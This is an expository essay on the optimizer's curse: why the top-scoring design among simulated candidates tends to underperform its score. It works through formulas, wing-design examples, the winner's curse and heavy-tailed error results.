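# The Optimizer's Curse When Selecting Designs by Simulated Performance

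## Why the best-scoring design tends to disappoint

The optimizer's curse is that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote for decision analysts, who rank projects by estimated value, but the same arithmetic applies to engineers who rank designs by simulated performance.

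A designer uses one simulator to compare many candidate designs. Each candidate's score is the performance the simulator predicts, and its true performance is what it would achieve if built and tested. Simulator error is the score minus the true performance, so a positive error means the score was too high. The designer sees only the scores, builds the candidate with the highest score, and learns the true performance of that design alone.

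*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) sets up a problem of this kind for aircraft wings. Thirty-eight numbers describe each wing, and the score is its lift-to-drag ratio, averaged over three flight speeds. A full flow simulation of one wing takes about 30 processor-core hours, and a search may use only 32 of these simulations. The designer can also query a surrogate, a fast learned model that predicts the result of a slower simulator or a real test, up to 4,096 times, at about a second per query. No wings are built, so the flow simulation stands in for true performance, as the most trusted evaluation often does in design research. The surrogate's error is the difference between its prediction and the flow simulation's result.

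Simulator error has two parts. Random simulation noise changes from run to run and averages out over repeated runs. Model error comes from missing physics, a coarse grid or gaps in a surrogate's training data, so it stays the same however often the designer runs the same simulator. Modern engineering simulators often have little random noise. Yang and colleagues found that repeated flow simulations of the same wing agreed in 800 of 809 cases, so the designer learns almost nothing new by rerunning a wing. Model error can still be large. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), a paper on power electronics, reports that changing the mesh moved the simulated stress in a ceramic layer by up to about 16% at some designs. That error is in the slow simulator itself, and a surrogate trained on its output inherits it.

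### Three worthless options and a general proof

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each truly worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error that has mean zero and standard deviation one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. This is because the highest estimate falls below zero only when all three do, which happens one time in eight, while a single estimate falls below zero half the time. An analyst who picks the top option and expects it to be worth its estimate will therefore be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

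If three equally good wings have scores whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 points of lift-to-drag ratio, the winning score will be 1.7 points too high on average. Decision analysts call this expected post-decision disappointment. We will call it overstatement, meaning the expected simulator error of the selected candidate. Whatever the units, it grows with the number of options, from 0.85 standard deviations for three to 1.54 for ten.

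Equal true values make the example easy, but the result does not depend on them. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a proof in two inequalities. Write $s_i$ for the score of candidate $i$ and $t_i$ for its true performance. Let $w$ be the candidate with the highest score and $b$ the candidate that is truly best. Then

$$s_w - t_w \;\ge\; s_w - t_b \;\ge\; s_b - t_b .$$

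The first inequality holds because the truly best candidate performs at least as well as the chosen one. The second holds because the chosen candidate scored at least as high as the truly best one. The right-hand side is the simulator error of the truly best candidate, which is determined by true performance rather than by score. If scores are unbiased, that error averages zero, so the chosen candidate's error averages zero or more.

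The last step assumes that the scores are conditionally unbiased, meaning that whatever the true performances are, each candidate's score equals its true performance on average, or $E[s_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_n] = t_i$. The proof does not require the errors to be normally distributed, independent or equal in size. It uses unbiasedness only at $b$, the truly best design, and the inequality holds as long as that design does not score too low on average.

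This condition is stronger than it may look, because a simulator can be right on average over all candidates and still break it. Suppose its predictions are all too close to the average wing's performance, so that poor wings score too high and good wings too low. The errors cancel over the whole set, yet the top scorer may well match or beat its score. The Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler propose deliberately pulls predictions toward the average in this way. For a simulator that returns the same number every time, "on average" has to mean over many design problems of the same sort, or over the designer's own uncertainty about where the simulator is wrong, since reruns would all give the same error. Any one winning design may turn out better than its score.

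An exact version of the argument shows where the overstatement comes from:

$$s_w - t_w = (t_b - t_w) + (s_w - s_b) + (s_b - t_b).$$

The first bracket is regret, the true performance the designer gives up by not choosing the best candidate. The second is the lead, the winning score minus the truly best candidate's score. The third averages zero, so the average overstatement is average regret plus average lead. It disappears only if the truly best candidate always comes top. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) derive a two-part form of this identity for online experiments, where a firm tries several versions of something and keeps the best performer. They argue that a wrong forecast and a wrong choice are separate losses, and that a method that reduces one can do badly on the other.

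In the three-option example regret is exactly zero, since no option is better than another, and the whole 0.85 is lead. Moving the true values apart makes the truly best option easier to find. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values evenly spaced, again with a standard deviation of one in each estimate. The overstatement figures they printed in 2006 were wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader noticed. A selection of the corrected values:

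| Gap between neighbouring true values | Overstatement | Chance of choosing the truly best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The 2006 paper gave 0.22 at a gap of one, less than half the correct value. The old numbers still circulate, and Ben-Haim reproduces them. The corrected values are worse for designers, because more than half of the original overstatement remains even when the options differ by one standard deviation of the error and the analyst picks correctly almost three times in four.

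The overstatement from selection is smaller when the candidates share errors. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with equal chances. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's estimate is too high on average by half the fixed amount. If the errors always move together, the winner's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the average overstatement is zero. A simulator that gets the air density wrong for every wing may therefore produce bad scores but very little overstatement from selection. Systematic bias is error present on average before anyone selects a design, and selection bias is the overstatement that remains after the designer removes systematic bias.

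### From oil leases to decision analysis

Oil companies ran into this problem early. According to AAPG Explorer's *bidding science saved*, Atlantic Refining won virtually every tract it bid on at one Gulf of Mexico lease sale in the early 1960s, then spent a couple of years in a budget squeeze. Its research staff studied the problem, and in 1971 Ed Capen, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell published their explanation. When several companies estimate the value of the same tract, some estimates are too high and some too low, and the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most. A company therefore tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Even if its estimates are right on average over all the tracts it bids on, they can be too high on average over the tracts it wins. A 1975 paper, *On Competitive Bidding*, formally modeled this hypothesis and found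 that it held much more generally.

*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reviews field evidence that is suggestive but less clear than the theory. In the 1969 Alaska North Slope sale, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. That gap is consistent with the winner's curse but doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. One group of economists calculated that 1,223 Gulf leases lost an average of about $192,000 each. Another group, using a different discount rate and different oil prices, found that the same sales had been profitable, although 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

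In 1974 Keith Brown showed that selection can lead to disappointment even without rival bidders. When a firm reviews many capital projects and funds a few, the funded projects will tend to earn less than projected, even if the projections are unbiased over the complete set. A designer choosing among simulated designs is in the same position. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) cites a survey of financial officers at Fortune 500 firms in which 80% thought that the revenue forecasts in project proposals were too high. Of these officers, 37% attributed this to intent and 36% to inexperience. Brown's argument requires neither, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming whoever ran the simulation.

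J. Richard Harrison and James March generalized the point in 1984 under the name "postdecision surprise", the difference between a decision's actual result and the decision maker's estimate of it. They showed that disappointment follows from any decision with great uncertainty or many alternatives. Thaler illustrates this with a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates it interviews, the better the person it hires, and the more likely that person is to fall short of expectations. Similarly, a wider design search usually finds a better wing, but the winning score moves further from the wing's true performance. *The Optimizer's Curse* cites all three of these earlier works.

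### The winner's curse and regression to the mean

People often use "winner's curse" and "optimizer's curse" as synonyms, and the two have the same statistical core. In an auction, competing bidders estimate the value of one object, while in design one simulator estimates the value of many. Thaler distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse: the winner pays more than the object is worth, or makes a smaller profit than expected. Only the second, milder version has a counterpart in design, because the designer does not pay a price based on the score.

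Having rivals also changes the remedy. An extra competitor gives a bidder a reason to bid more, to win, but also a reason to bid less, because winning against many others suggests the bidder overestimated. How far to lower a bid therefore depends on what the others do. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) models both curses with the same equation, but treats this dependence as a strategic question and leaves it out. Atlantic responded by bidding roughly 30% of its own estimate. If a designer multiplied every score by 0.3, the ranking would not change, and they would build the same wing.

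One classroom experiment in Thaler's review does apply to design selection. Students bid for jars of coins worth 8 dollars each. Their estimates averaged only 5.13 dollars, yet the winning bids averaged 10.01 dollars. Simulation teams sometimes defend a winning score by pointing out that their simulator is conservative, but selection can more than cancel that bias, as it did in this experiment with some help from eager bidding.

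Regression to the mean is the other closely related effect. A measurement far above the average of its population probably has a positive error in it, so the true value is probably nearer the average. Rasmusen applies this to company projects and notes that the effect is symmetric. An unusually bad estimate is probably too pessimistic, but nobody discovers the error because managers reject those projects. Regression to the mean applies even to a single wing with an extreme score, without any selection among designs, as long as the wing belongs to a population with an average to regress toward. The two-inequality proof takes the true values as fixed, so it needs no population, but it gives only an average over repeated selections and no estimate for a particular winner. If the best of five scores is still below the average for wings of that type, regression to the mean predicts that the winner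 will do better than its score, even though winners do worse than their scores on average.

### When the choice is right and when it is wrong

The top-scoring candidate can still be the best choice even though its forecast is too optimistic. Suppose all candidates come from one population and their scores carry independent normal errors of equal size. A higher score then always means a higher expected true performance, and Rasmusen proves this for a wider class of symmetric, single-peaked distributions. Another candidate may truly be better, but the designer has no way to make a better choice from the scores. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same point in a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, where he stresses that the decision can be perfectly good even though the estimate of value is too optimistic.

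A wrong forecast can do a lot of damage even when there is no wrong choice, as with the three worthless options. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes a synthetic version of the problem of assigning refugees to cities, in which no assignment could raise employment above what random placement achieves. The standard method picks the assignment with a fitted model and then evaluates it with a model of the same kind. On the synthetic problem, it produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugee matching report gains of 22 to 75%. The experiment shows that the method could have produced numbers of that size even if the real gains were zero, though it does not show that the published gains are false. Of 55 *Management Science* papers that fitted a model, optimized a decision with it and reported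 the improvement, 53 relied on model-based evaluation.

The forecast turns into a decision as soon as there is an existing design to compare with. Its performance is known, so it does not regress, while the new candidate's score does. For normal distributions Rasmusen derives the score a newcomer needs before it is worth adopting:

$$s^{*} = t_0 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_t^2}\,(t_0 - m).$$

Here $t_0$ is the known performance of the existing design, $m$ is the average true performance of new candidates, $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the simulator error, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of true performance among candidates. Suppose the existing design performs at 100 and new candidates average 90, with a standard deviation of 15 in both true performance and error. A new design then has to score 110 to be worth the switch, and one that scores 105 is probably worse than the existing design.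 If the standard deviation of the error is 40 instead, the threshold rises to 171. So even when the top scorer is the right choice among the new designs, replacing the existing design with it may be a mistake.

The ranking among the new designs can be wrong too if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose a type of wing has an average lift-to-drag ratio of 20. Wing A scores 30 in a simulation whose typical error is a third of the real spread between wings. Wing B scores 32 in a cruder simulation whose typical error equals that spread. Rasmusen's formula gives an expected true value of 29 for A and 26 for B, so A is the better choice despite its lower score. Reliability differs in this way whenever a search mixes results from different simulators or includes regions where one simulator is less accurate. The ranking can also be wrong when candidates come from different populations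 or when errors are occasionally very large.

Model error that depends on the design is harder to deal with. *SIRIS* (2026), on simulators for computer-systems research, summarizes older literature showing that an equal error on every candidate cancels when the designer compares them, whereas an error that varies between candidates can widen, narrow or reverse the gap between them. In *Fidelity Regret*, Flynn (2026) measured how often the choice goes wrong in the design of genetic circuits, sets of genes that make a cell compute a logical function. For each of 72 combinations of gene library, circuit and quality measure, Flynn scored every design in an enumerated set with a simple simulator and a more detailed reference model. The simple simulator's top design was also the reference model's best in only 6 of the 72. On a scale from 0 for the best design to 1 for the worst, the regret from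 choosing the simple simulator's top design averaged 0.369, and it was 0.5 or more in 25 combinations.

Part of the regret in those figures comes from optimizing the wrong quantity rather than from the optimizer's curse, because some of Flynn's reference models measure a different physical property from the fast simulator. The reference scores also combine laboratory measurements of single gates, and no whole circuit was tested. For one yeast library, average regret was 0.113 when the reference was the quality of the circuit's output signal and 0.801 when it was the burden on the cell's growth, which the fast simulator does not represent. Lowering the winning score would not help in the second case, because the designer would still build a circuit that slows the cell's growth.

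## Estimating the overstatement from the number of candidates

Three equally good options give an average overstatement of 0.85 standard deviations. Real wings differ in quality, so a high score comes partly from a good wing and partly from an error in its favor. The share of each depends on how much the wings differ and how accurate the simulator is, and a simple formula gives it for normal distributions.

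Suppose that true performance varies among the candidates with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the simulator adds an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. The scores then have variance $\sigma^2+\tau^2$. The share of that variance that reflects real differences between designs is the shrinkage factor,

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}.$$

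A candidate that scores $s$ has an expected true performance of $\mu + \lambda(s-\mu)$. If $\lambda$ is one half, a wing that scores 6 points above average should turn out about 3 points above average, and the other 3 points are error.

Let $m_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The best of $n$ scores is then, on average, $m_n\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$ above the mean. A fraction $\lambda$ of that lead is real and the rest is overstatement:

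$$\text{real gain} = m_n\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}, \qquad \text{overstatement} = m_n\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}.$$

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the same result for AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best. Hu and Tang identify the gain formula as the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

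The ratio of overstatement to real gain is $\tau^2/\sigma^2$ for any number of candidates. In this model, a wider search therefore always finds a better design on average, though this can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Halving the simulator's error cuts the overstatement to about a quarter if the error is small compared with the real differences between designs, but only to about half if the error is much larger than those differences.

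### How the expected maximum grows

The highest of $n$ independent draws is below $z$ only if all $n$ of them are. That has probability $\Phi(z)^n$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that one standard normal draw falls below $z$. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and averaging $z$ over that density gives

$$m_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. There is no convenient closed form for general $n$. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists numerical values up to $n=200$. For larger searches, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give $m_n \approx (0.2069\,\ln\ln n + 0.942)^4$, which works for sample sizes from 2 to 100 million.

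| Candidates $n$ | $m_n$ | $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The last column shows why the growth is slow. The highest of $n$ normal draws should be near the level $z$ that a single draw exceeds about once in $n$ tries. The chance that a draw exceeds $z$ falls off roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$, and setting $e^{-z^2/2}=1/n$ gives $z=\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

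The value $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ is always an upper bound on $m_n$. For any positive $a$, $e^{a m_n}$ is at most the expected value of $e^{a\cdot\max}$, which is at most the sum of the corresponding expected values for the individual draws, $n e^{a^2/2}$. Taking logarithms gives $m_n \le (\ln n)/a + a/2$, and choosing $a=\sqrt{2\ln n}$ gives the bound. However, the bound is a poor estimate for small searches. With four candidates it is 1.67 and the true value is 1.03, as Hu and Tang warn, and even with a million candidates it is about 8% too high.

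Going from a thousand candidates to a million adds 1.62 to $m_n$, about as much as going from one candidate to twelve, so miscounting the candidates does little harm. Around $n=1{,}000$, a factor-of-two error in the count changes $m_n$ by only about 6%, whereas a wrong estimate of $\tau$ can change the estimated overstatement much more.

### A wing example

Suppose wings have an average lift-to-drag ratio of 25, and true performance and simulator error each have a standard deviation of 2 points. Then $\lambda$ is one half and the scores have a standard deviation of 2.83.

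| Wings scored | Winning score | True performance of the winner | Overstatement | Chance that the winner is as good as its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 2.2 | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000 | 34.2 | 29.6 | 4.6 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 38.8 | 31.9 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000,001 |

Searching more candidates increases both the real gain and the overstatement. The winning score from the million-wing search is 4.6 points higher than the one from the thousand-wing search, but the wing itself is only 2.3 points better, so the overstatement has also grown by 2.3 points.

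The last column comes from a calculation for the case $\sigma=\tau$. A wing whose score is $M$ standard deviations above the mean then has a chance of $1-\Phi(M)$ of matching or beating that score. Applying $\Phi$ to normal draws turns them into uniform draws between 0 and 1, and the highest of $n$ uniform draws averages $n/(n+1)$. The highest-scoring wing therefore has an average chance of $1/(n+1)$ of matching or beating its score, which makes this unusual with ten candidates and means it should almost never happen with a thousand.

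These numbers are invented, but the scale is realistic. The best wing that Yang and colleagues recorded had a lift-to-drag ratio of 34.0 in the flow simulation. Their benchmark rejects results above 40 as invalid, so a winning score of 38.8 would pass. Such a score is also easy to produce, because at about a second per query the surrogate can score a thousand wings in 17 minutes and a million in about twelve days.

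The designer cannot calculate the overstatement from the scores alone. In the thousand-wing search, the scores have a standard deviation of 2.83 points, and the winner is 9.2 points above the average. A perfect simulator could produce these scores if the wings truly differed by that much, in which case the overstatement would be zero. A simulator whose errors have a standard deviation of 2.83 points could also produce them if all the wings were equally good, and the overstatement would then be 9.2 points. To tell these cases apart, the designer needs to know the true performance of some designs.

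Winning scores from different simulators are hard to compare for the same reason. If a better simulator halves the error to 1 point, the winning score among 1,000 wings falls from 34.2 to 32.2, while the winner's true performance rises from 29.6 to 30.8. Someone who judged the two simulators by their winning scores would prefer the worse one. The designer would have to score about 27,000 candidates with the original simulator to find a wing as good as the better simulator's winner.

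### What repeated runs can fix

Suppose that half of the error variance in the wing example is random simulation noise and half is model error, so each contributes 2 to $\tau^2=4$. Averaging $r$ runs of every wing leaves an error variance of $2+2/r$. With 1,000 wings, the overstatement falls from 4.6 with one run to 3.7 with two, 3.2 with four and 2.9 with ten, and approaches 2.6 as the number of runs grows. The selected wing's true performance rises from 29.6 with one run towards a limit of 30.3, because reducing the noise makes the selection more accurate.

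Runs cost money, so a fairer comparison fixes their total number. With 1,000 runs, a designer can run 1,000 wings once or 500 wings twice. The selected wing has a true performance of about 29.6 under both plans, but the overstatement is 4.6 under the first and 3.4 under the second. Running 250 wings four times each lowers the overstatement further, to 2.8, and the selected wing is only slightly worse, at 29.4. In this example, some repetition makes the forecast considerably better with almost no loss in design quality.

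That advice helps only when the simulation is noisy, and the flow simulation in *WingBench* has almost no noise. If all of $\tau^2$ is model error, the overstatement stays at 4.6 no matter how many times the simulation is run.

*Decision System Engineering* calculates a similar floor for a leaderboard of 20 equally good AI models. Each judge's scores contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a lasting preference for or against each model with a standard deviation of 0.5, both on a log-odds scale. One judge overstates the winner by 2.09. Ten judges whose lasting preferences have a correlation of 0.9 overstate it by 1.07, and adding more such judges cannot reduce the overstatement below 0.89. A single simulator run many times is the extreme case because every run has the same lasting errors.

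Collecting more real-world data can reduce some errors that repeated simulation runs cannot. Many simulators of business operations draw random inputs, such as customer arrivals, from distributions fitted to records of the real system. *Data-driven Ranking and Selection under Input Uncertainty* (2017) distinguishes the error from running such a simulator a finite number of times from the error in the fitted distributions. Longer runs reduce only the first kind. *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection* (2025) studies how to spend money on additional real-world data when all the candidates use the same fitted inputs. Sharing inputs also affects the overstatement, because an error in them can push many scores in the same direction.

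### When candidates share errors

Let $\rho$ be the fraction of the error variance that comes from an error common to every candidate. Like the wrong air density, this common error cannot change which wing comes top. If it averages zero over many searches, only the remaining variance counts:

$$\text{overstatement} = m_n\,\frac{(1-\rho)\tau^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+(1-\rho)\tau^2}}.$$

If the thousand wings share half of their error variance, the overstatement falls from 4.6 to 2.6, the same as with endless repetition. If they share 90% of it, the overstatement falls to 0.6 and the winner's true performance is 31.2, close to the 31.5 that a perfect simulator would give. The forecast for any one search can still be poor, because the common error then has a standard deviation of 1.9 points and can't be detected from the ranking.

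Shared errors are common in practice. Smith and Winkler give the example of an oil field, where every development plan uses the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground. They also note that negative correlation between errors makes the disappointment larger. Hu and Tang measured how much error was shared within sets of rewritten instructions. All the rewrites in a round were compared with the same current version on the same test questions, and the error specific to individual rewrites made up only 44 to 60% of the total error variance. Using the total error in the formula would have predicted too much overstatement.

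A systematic bias is an error shared by all the estimates that does not average zero. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, show that if every estimate is too high by 0.5 on average, the expected disappointment rises by 0.5 for any number of options. With four equally good options and a standard deviation of one in the estimates, it rises from 1.03 to 1.53. Subtracting the average error from each estimate removes only the added 0.5, so the expected disappointment is still 1.03.

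Errors can also be shared within a family of similar designs instead of across all designs. A surrogate that overestimates the performance of one highly swept wing will probably do the same for its near-copies. If a search of 1,000 wings consists of 100 families of almost identical wings, it behaves like a search of 100 candidates, with an overstatement of 3.5 instead of 4.6. Because $m_n$ grows slowly, even a tenfold mistake in the effective number of candidates changes the answer by only about a quarter. The right number to use is much less clear for an optimizer that proposes new wings based on earlier scores, and the formula for independent draws may be inaccurate in that case.

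### When some scores are less reliable

If the simulator is more accurate for some candidates than for others, the top score tends to come from those it scores less accurately. *Decision System Engineering* illustrates this with ten bidders who estimate the value of the same object, with errors whose standard deviations range from 0.2 to 1.1. The most precise bidder has the highest estimate in only 0.85% of contests, and the least precise in 20.5%. The winner's average overestimate is 0.30 when the most precise bidder wins and 1.41 when the least precise wins. Simulated scores for ten equally good designs, with errors of these sizes, would show the same pattern.

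When designs truly differ, the simulator's error can lead the designer to choose a worse design as well as overestimate its performance. Suppose that the error is 1 point for 900 of the wings and 4 points for the other 100, perhaps because they have unusual shapes. The best score among the 900 averages 32.2, and the wing with that score truly achieves 30.7 on average. The best score among the 100 averages 36.2, but that wing truly achieves only 27.2 on average. A designer who picks the top score will therefore usually build a wing from the 100, which is on average 3.5 points worse than the best-scoring wing from the 900. Using a single average value of $\tau$ for all the wings would hide this problem.

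Removing systematic bias can even make the choice worse. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö construct an example with twenty options. Ten have true values with a standard deviation of 4, and estimates that are accurate to within about 1 but too high by 2 on average. The other ten have true values with a standard deviation of 1, and estimates that are too high by only 0.1 on average but have an error of 10. By the formula above, the top scorer in the first group is truly worth about 6.0, and the top scorer in the second about 0.15. Correcting the biases lowers the accurate estimates by 2 and the less accurate ones by only 0.1, so the decision maker becomes more likely to choose an option that is worth almost nothing.

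### When the true values are far apart

The formula treats the candidates' true values as random draws, but a designer may have a few fixed designs whose true values differ by known steps. Smith and Winkler's three evenly spaced options test how much this matters. The table below compares the formula with their printed and corrected figures. It uses $\tau=1$ and sets $\sigma$ to the sample standard deviation of the three true values, which equals the gap between adjacent values.

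| Gap between true values | Printed in 2006 | Corrected in 2007 | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 2.6 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

For gaps up to about one standard deviation, the formula is close to the corrected values. Compared with the printed values, it would wrongly have seemed far too pessimistic already at a gap of 0.6. The formula is too pessimistic at wider gaps, and at 2.6 it gives three times the correct answer. This is because random true values are sometimes close together even when their spread is large, and errors then decide the winner, whereas evenly spaced options with a large spread are never that close.

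Large searches rarely benefit from wide gaps. Among 1,000 wings with the spread in the example, the truly best one is on average only about 0.6 points better than the runner-up, less than a third of the standard deviation of the error, and many others are just behind. A designer choosing between three very different concepts may see an overstatement as low as those at the bottom of the table, but one who has generated a thousand variations on a concept should use the formula.

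### Testing the formula on real selections

Selection can inflate a score even with only one candidate, if the designer adopts it only when it beats the existing design. Hu and Tang consider a change that truly makes things worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error. It looks like an improvement 16% of the time, and the measured gain is then too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. In the wing example, a new wing that is truly 2 points worse than a well-measured existing one would sometimes look better, by about 1 point on average. A designer who relied on $m_1=0$ for a single candidate would miss this overstatement.

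Hu and Tang built that extra condition into the formula and tested it on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the system scored them on a small set of questions and adopted the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers then measured accuracy on 600 other questions. Across 72 adoptions in the first round, the average overstatement matched the prediction well for the smaller question sets:

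| Questions used for selection | Observed overstatement (percentage points) | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The predicted and observed overstatements agree only on average. With 16 questions, the observed overstatement was 1.9 points in one setting, where the prediction was 5.9, and 12.9 points in another, where the prediction was 7.0, although each observed figure is based on only four to six adoptions. The prediction used estimates of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from separate pilot runs, which a designer starting a new project would not have.

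The formula also did worse in later rounds, when the system reused the same questions. With 16 questions, the gain of a new version over the earlier winner it replaced was overstated by 5.2 points on average, while the formula predicted 9.7. The earlier winner's score was already too high, which made it harder to beat and reduced the apparent gain of whatever replaced it. But the final score was still 13.6 points too high after 11 to 20 rounds, relative to the starting version's own error. A designer who improves a wing over many rounds should therefore distinguish how much the latest improvement is overstated from how much the final score is.

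In a separate check, Hu and Tang compared the winner's lead over the average candidate on the selection questions with its lead on other questions. With 16 selection questions, between 1 and 51% of the lead remained on the other questions, depending on the model and the task. The normal formula predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064, and one that used the actual distribution of true effects had an average error of 0.034. The normal formula overestimated the fraction where a few rewrites were extremely bad, because those failures increased $\sigma^2$, and with it $\lambda$, but did not help to tell the good candidates apart. Similarly, if a search includes many hopeless wing shapes, the spread in true performance will look large and the scores will look reliable, even though the wings competing for first place may differ very little.

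## Checking whether rare, large errors fill the top of the ranking

The normal formula assumes that very large errors practically never happen. Under this formula, if errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, an error of 15 points is so unlikely that no search would ever encounter one. But real simulators can be that wrong about a few designs, for instance where a surrogate extrapolates far beyond its training data. An artifact is a rare candidate that scores very well only because of such an error.

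In the earlier wing example, the average is 25, and true performance and error each have a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose that an artifact adds 15 points to the score of one wing in 10,000.

| Wings scored | Chance that the winner is an artifact | Winning score | True performance of the winner | True performance if there were no artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 34.7 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
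| 10,000 | 60% | 39.0 | 27.5 | 30.4 |
| 100,000 | over 99% | 44.3 | 27.1 | 31.2 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99% | 47.1 | 28.5 | 31.9 |

The million-wing search finds a worse wing than the thousand-wing search, even though its score is 12 points higher. A million wings include about 100 artifacts, and the best of these outscores every ordinary wing. The search is therefore effectively choosing among only the artifacts, so the winner is about as good as the best of 100 wings.

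An ordinary accuracy check would miss this. The artifacts raise the variance of the simulator error only from 4 to 4.02, and a test of 100 randomly chosen wings would include an artifact about 1% of the time. A limit on plausible scores doesn't help much either. If the designer threw out every score above 40, the winner of the million-wing search would almost always be an artifact scoring just under 40. Its true performance would be about 25, no better than that of a wing picked at random.

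The size of the error matters as well as its frequency. If the hole added 3 points instead of 15, an artifact would win only about 1% of million-wing searches.

### When the error has the heavier tail

The tail of a distribution is the chance of a value beyond some high level. Selection depends on how quickly that chance falls as the level rises, for both the error and true performance.

Suppose half of all wings are good, 2 points above average, and half are poor, 2 points below. To score at least $t$ points above average, a good wing needs an error of at least $t-2$ and a poor wing needs an error of at least $t+2$. The odds that a wing with such a score is good are the chance of the first error divided by the chance of the second. The table gives these odds for three kinds of error: a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, an exponential error that exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x/2}$,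 and a power-law error that exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ (for $x$ above 1).

| Score above average | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 4 | 118 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| at least 10 | 32,000 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| at least 20 | 590 million to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |

With normal errors, the odds that a wing is good keep rising with its score. With exponential errors, the odds stop rising beyond a certain score. With power-law errors, very high scores bring the odds back down towards even, where they were before the designer ran the simulator.

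Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call an error heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{ax}P(\text{error}>x)$ grows without limit for every $a>0$. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually only one of the two is very large.

Their theorem considers all candidates that score above a threshold and asks what happens as the threshold rises. It assumes that

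- simulator error and true performance are independent;
- true performance has a finite mean;
- the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed: the chance that the sum of two independent errors exceeds $x$ approaches twice the chance that a single error does;
- true performance has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, meaning that for some $p>1$ the ratio $t^p\,P(\text{true}>t)/P(\text{error}>t)$ goes to zero.

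The selected candidates' average true performance then returns to the average of all candidates. The same limit applies to the best of $n$ independent candidates, because the winner is a random draw from the possible candidates that would score above the second-highest score, once that score is given.

A companion theorem covers errors with very light tails, such as normal errors, where the chance of exceeding $t+1$ becomes negligible compared with the chance of exceeding $t$ as $t$ grows. If true performance has no upper limit, the average true performance of the selected candidates then rises without limit. A heavy-tailed error does not by itself ruin the selection, because if true performance has an equally heavy tail, a candidate with an extraordinary score may actually perform extraordinarily well.

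In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied the correlation between score and true performance among the top-scoring fraction of candidates. They also mostly assume that error and true performance are independent. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than true performance, the correlation among the top scorers becomes negative. They call this the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection does harm; in the weak form, it is only useless. This is consistent with the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, in which true performance ends up at the average rather than below it, because the harm is the loss of what milder selection had gained.

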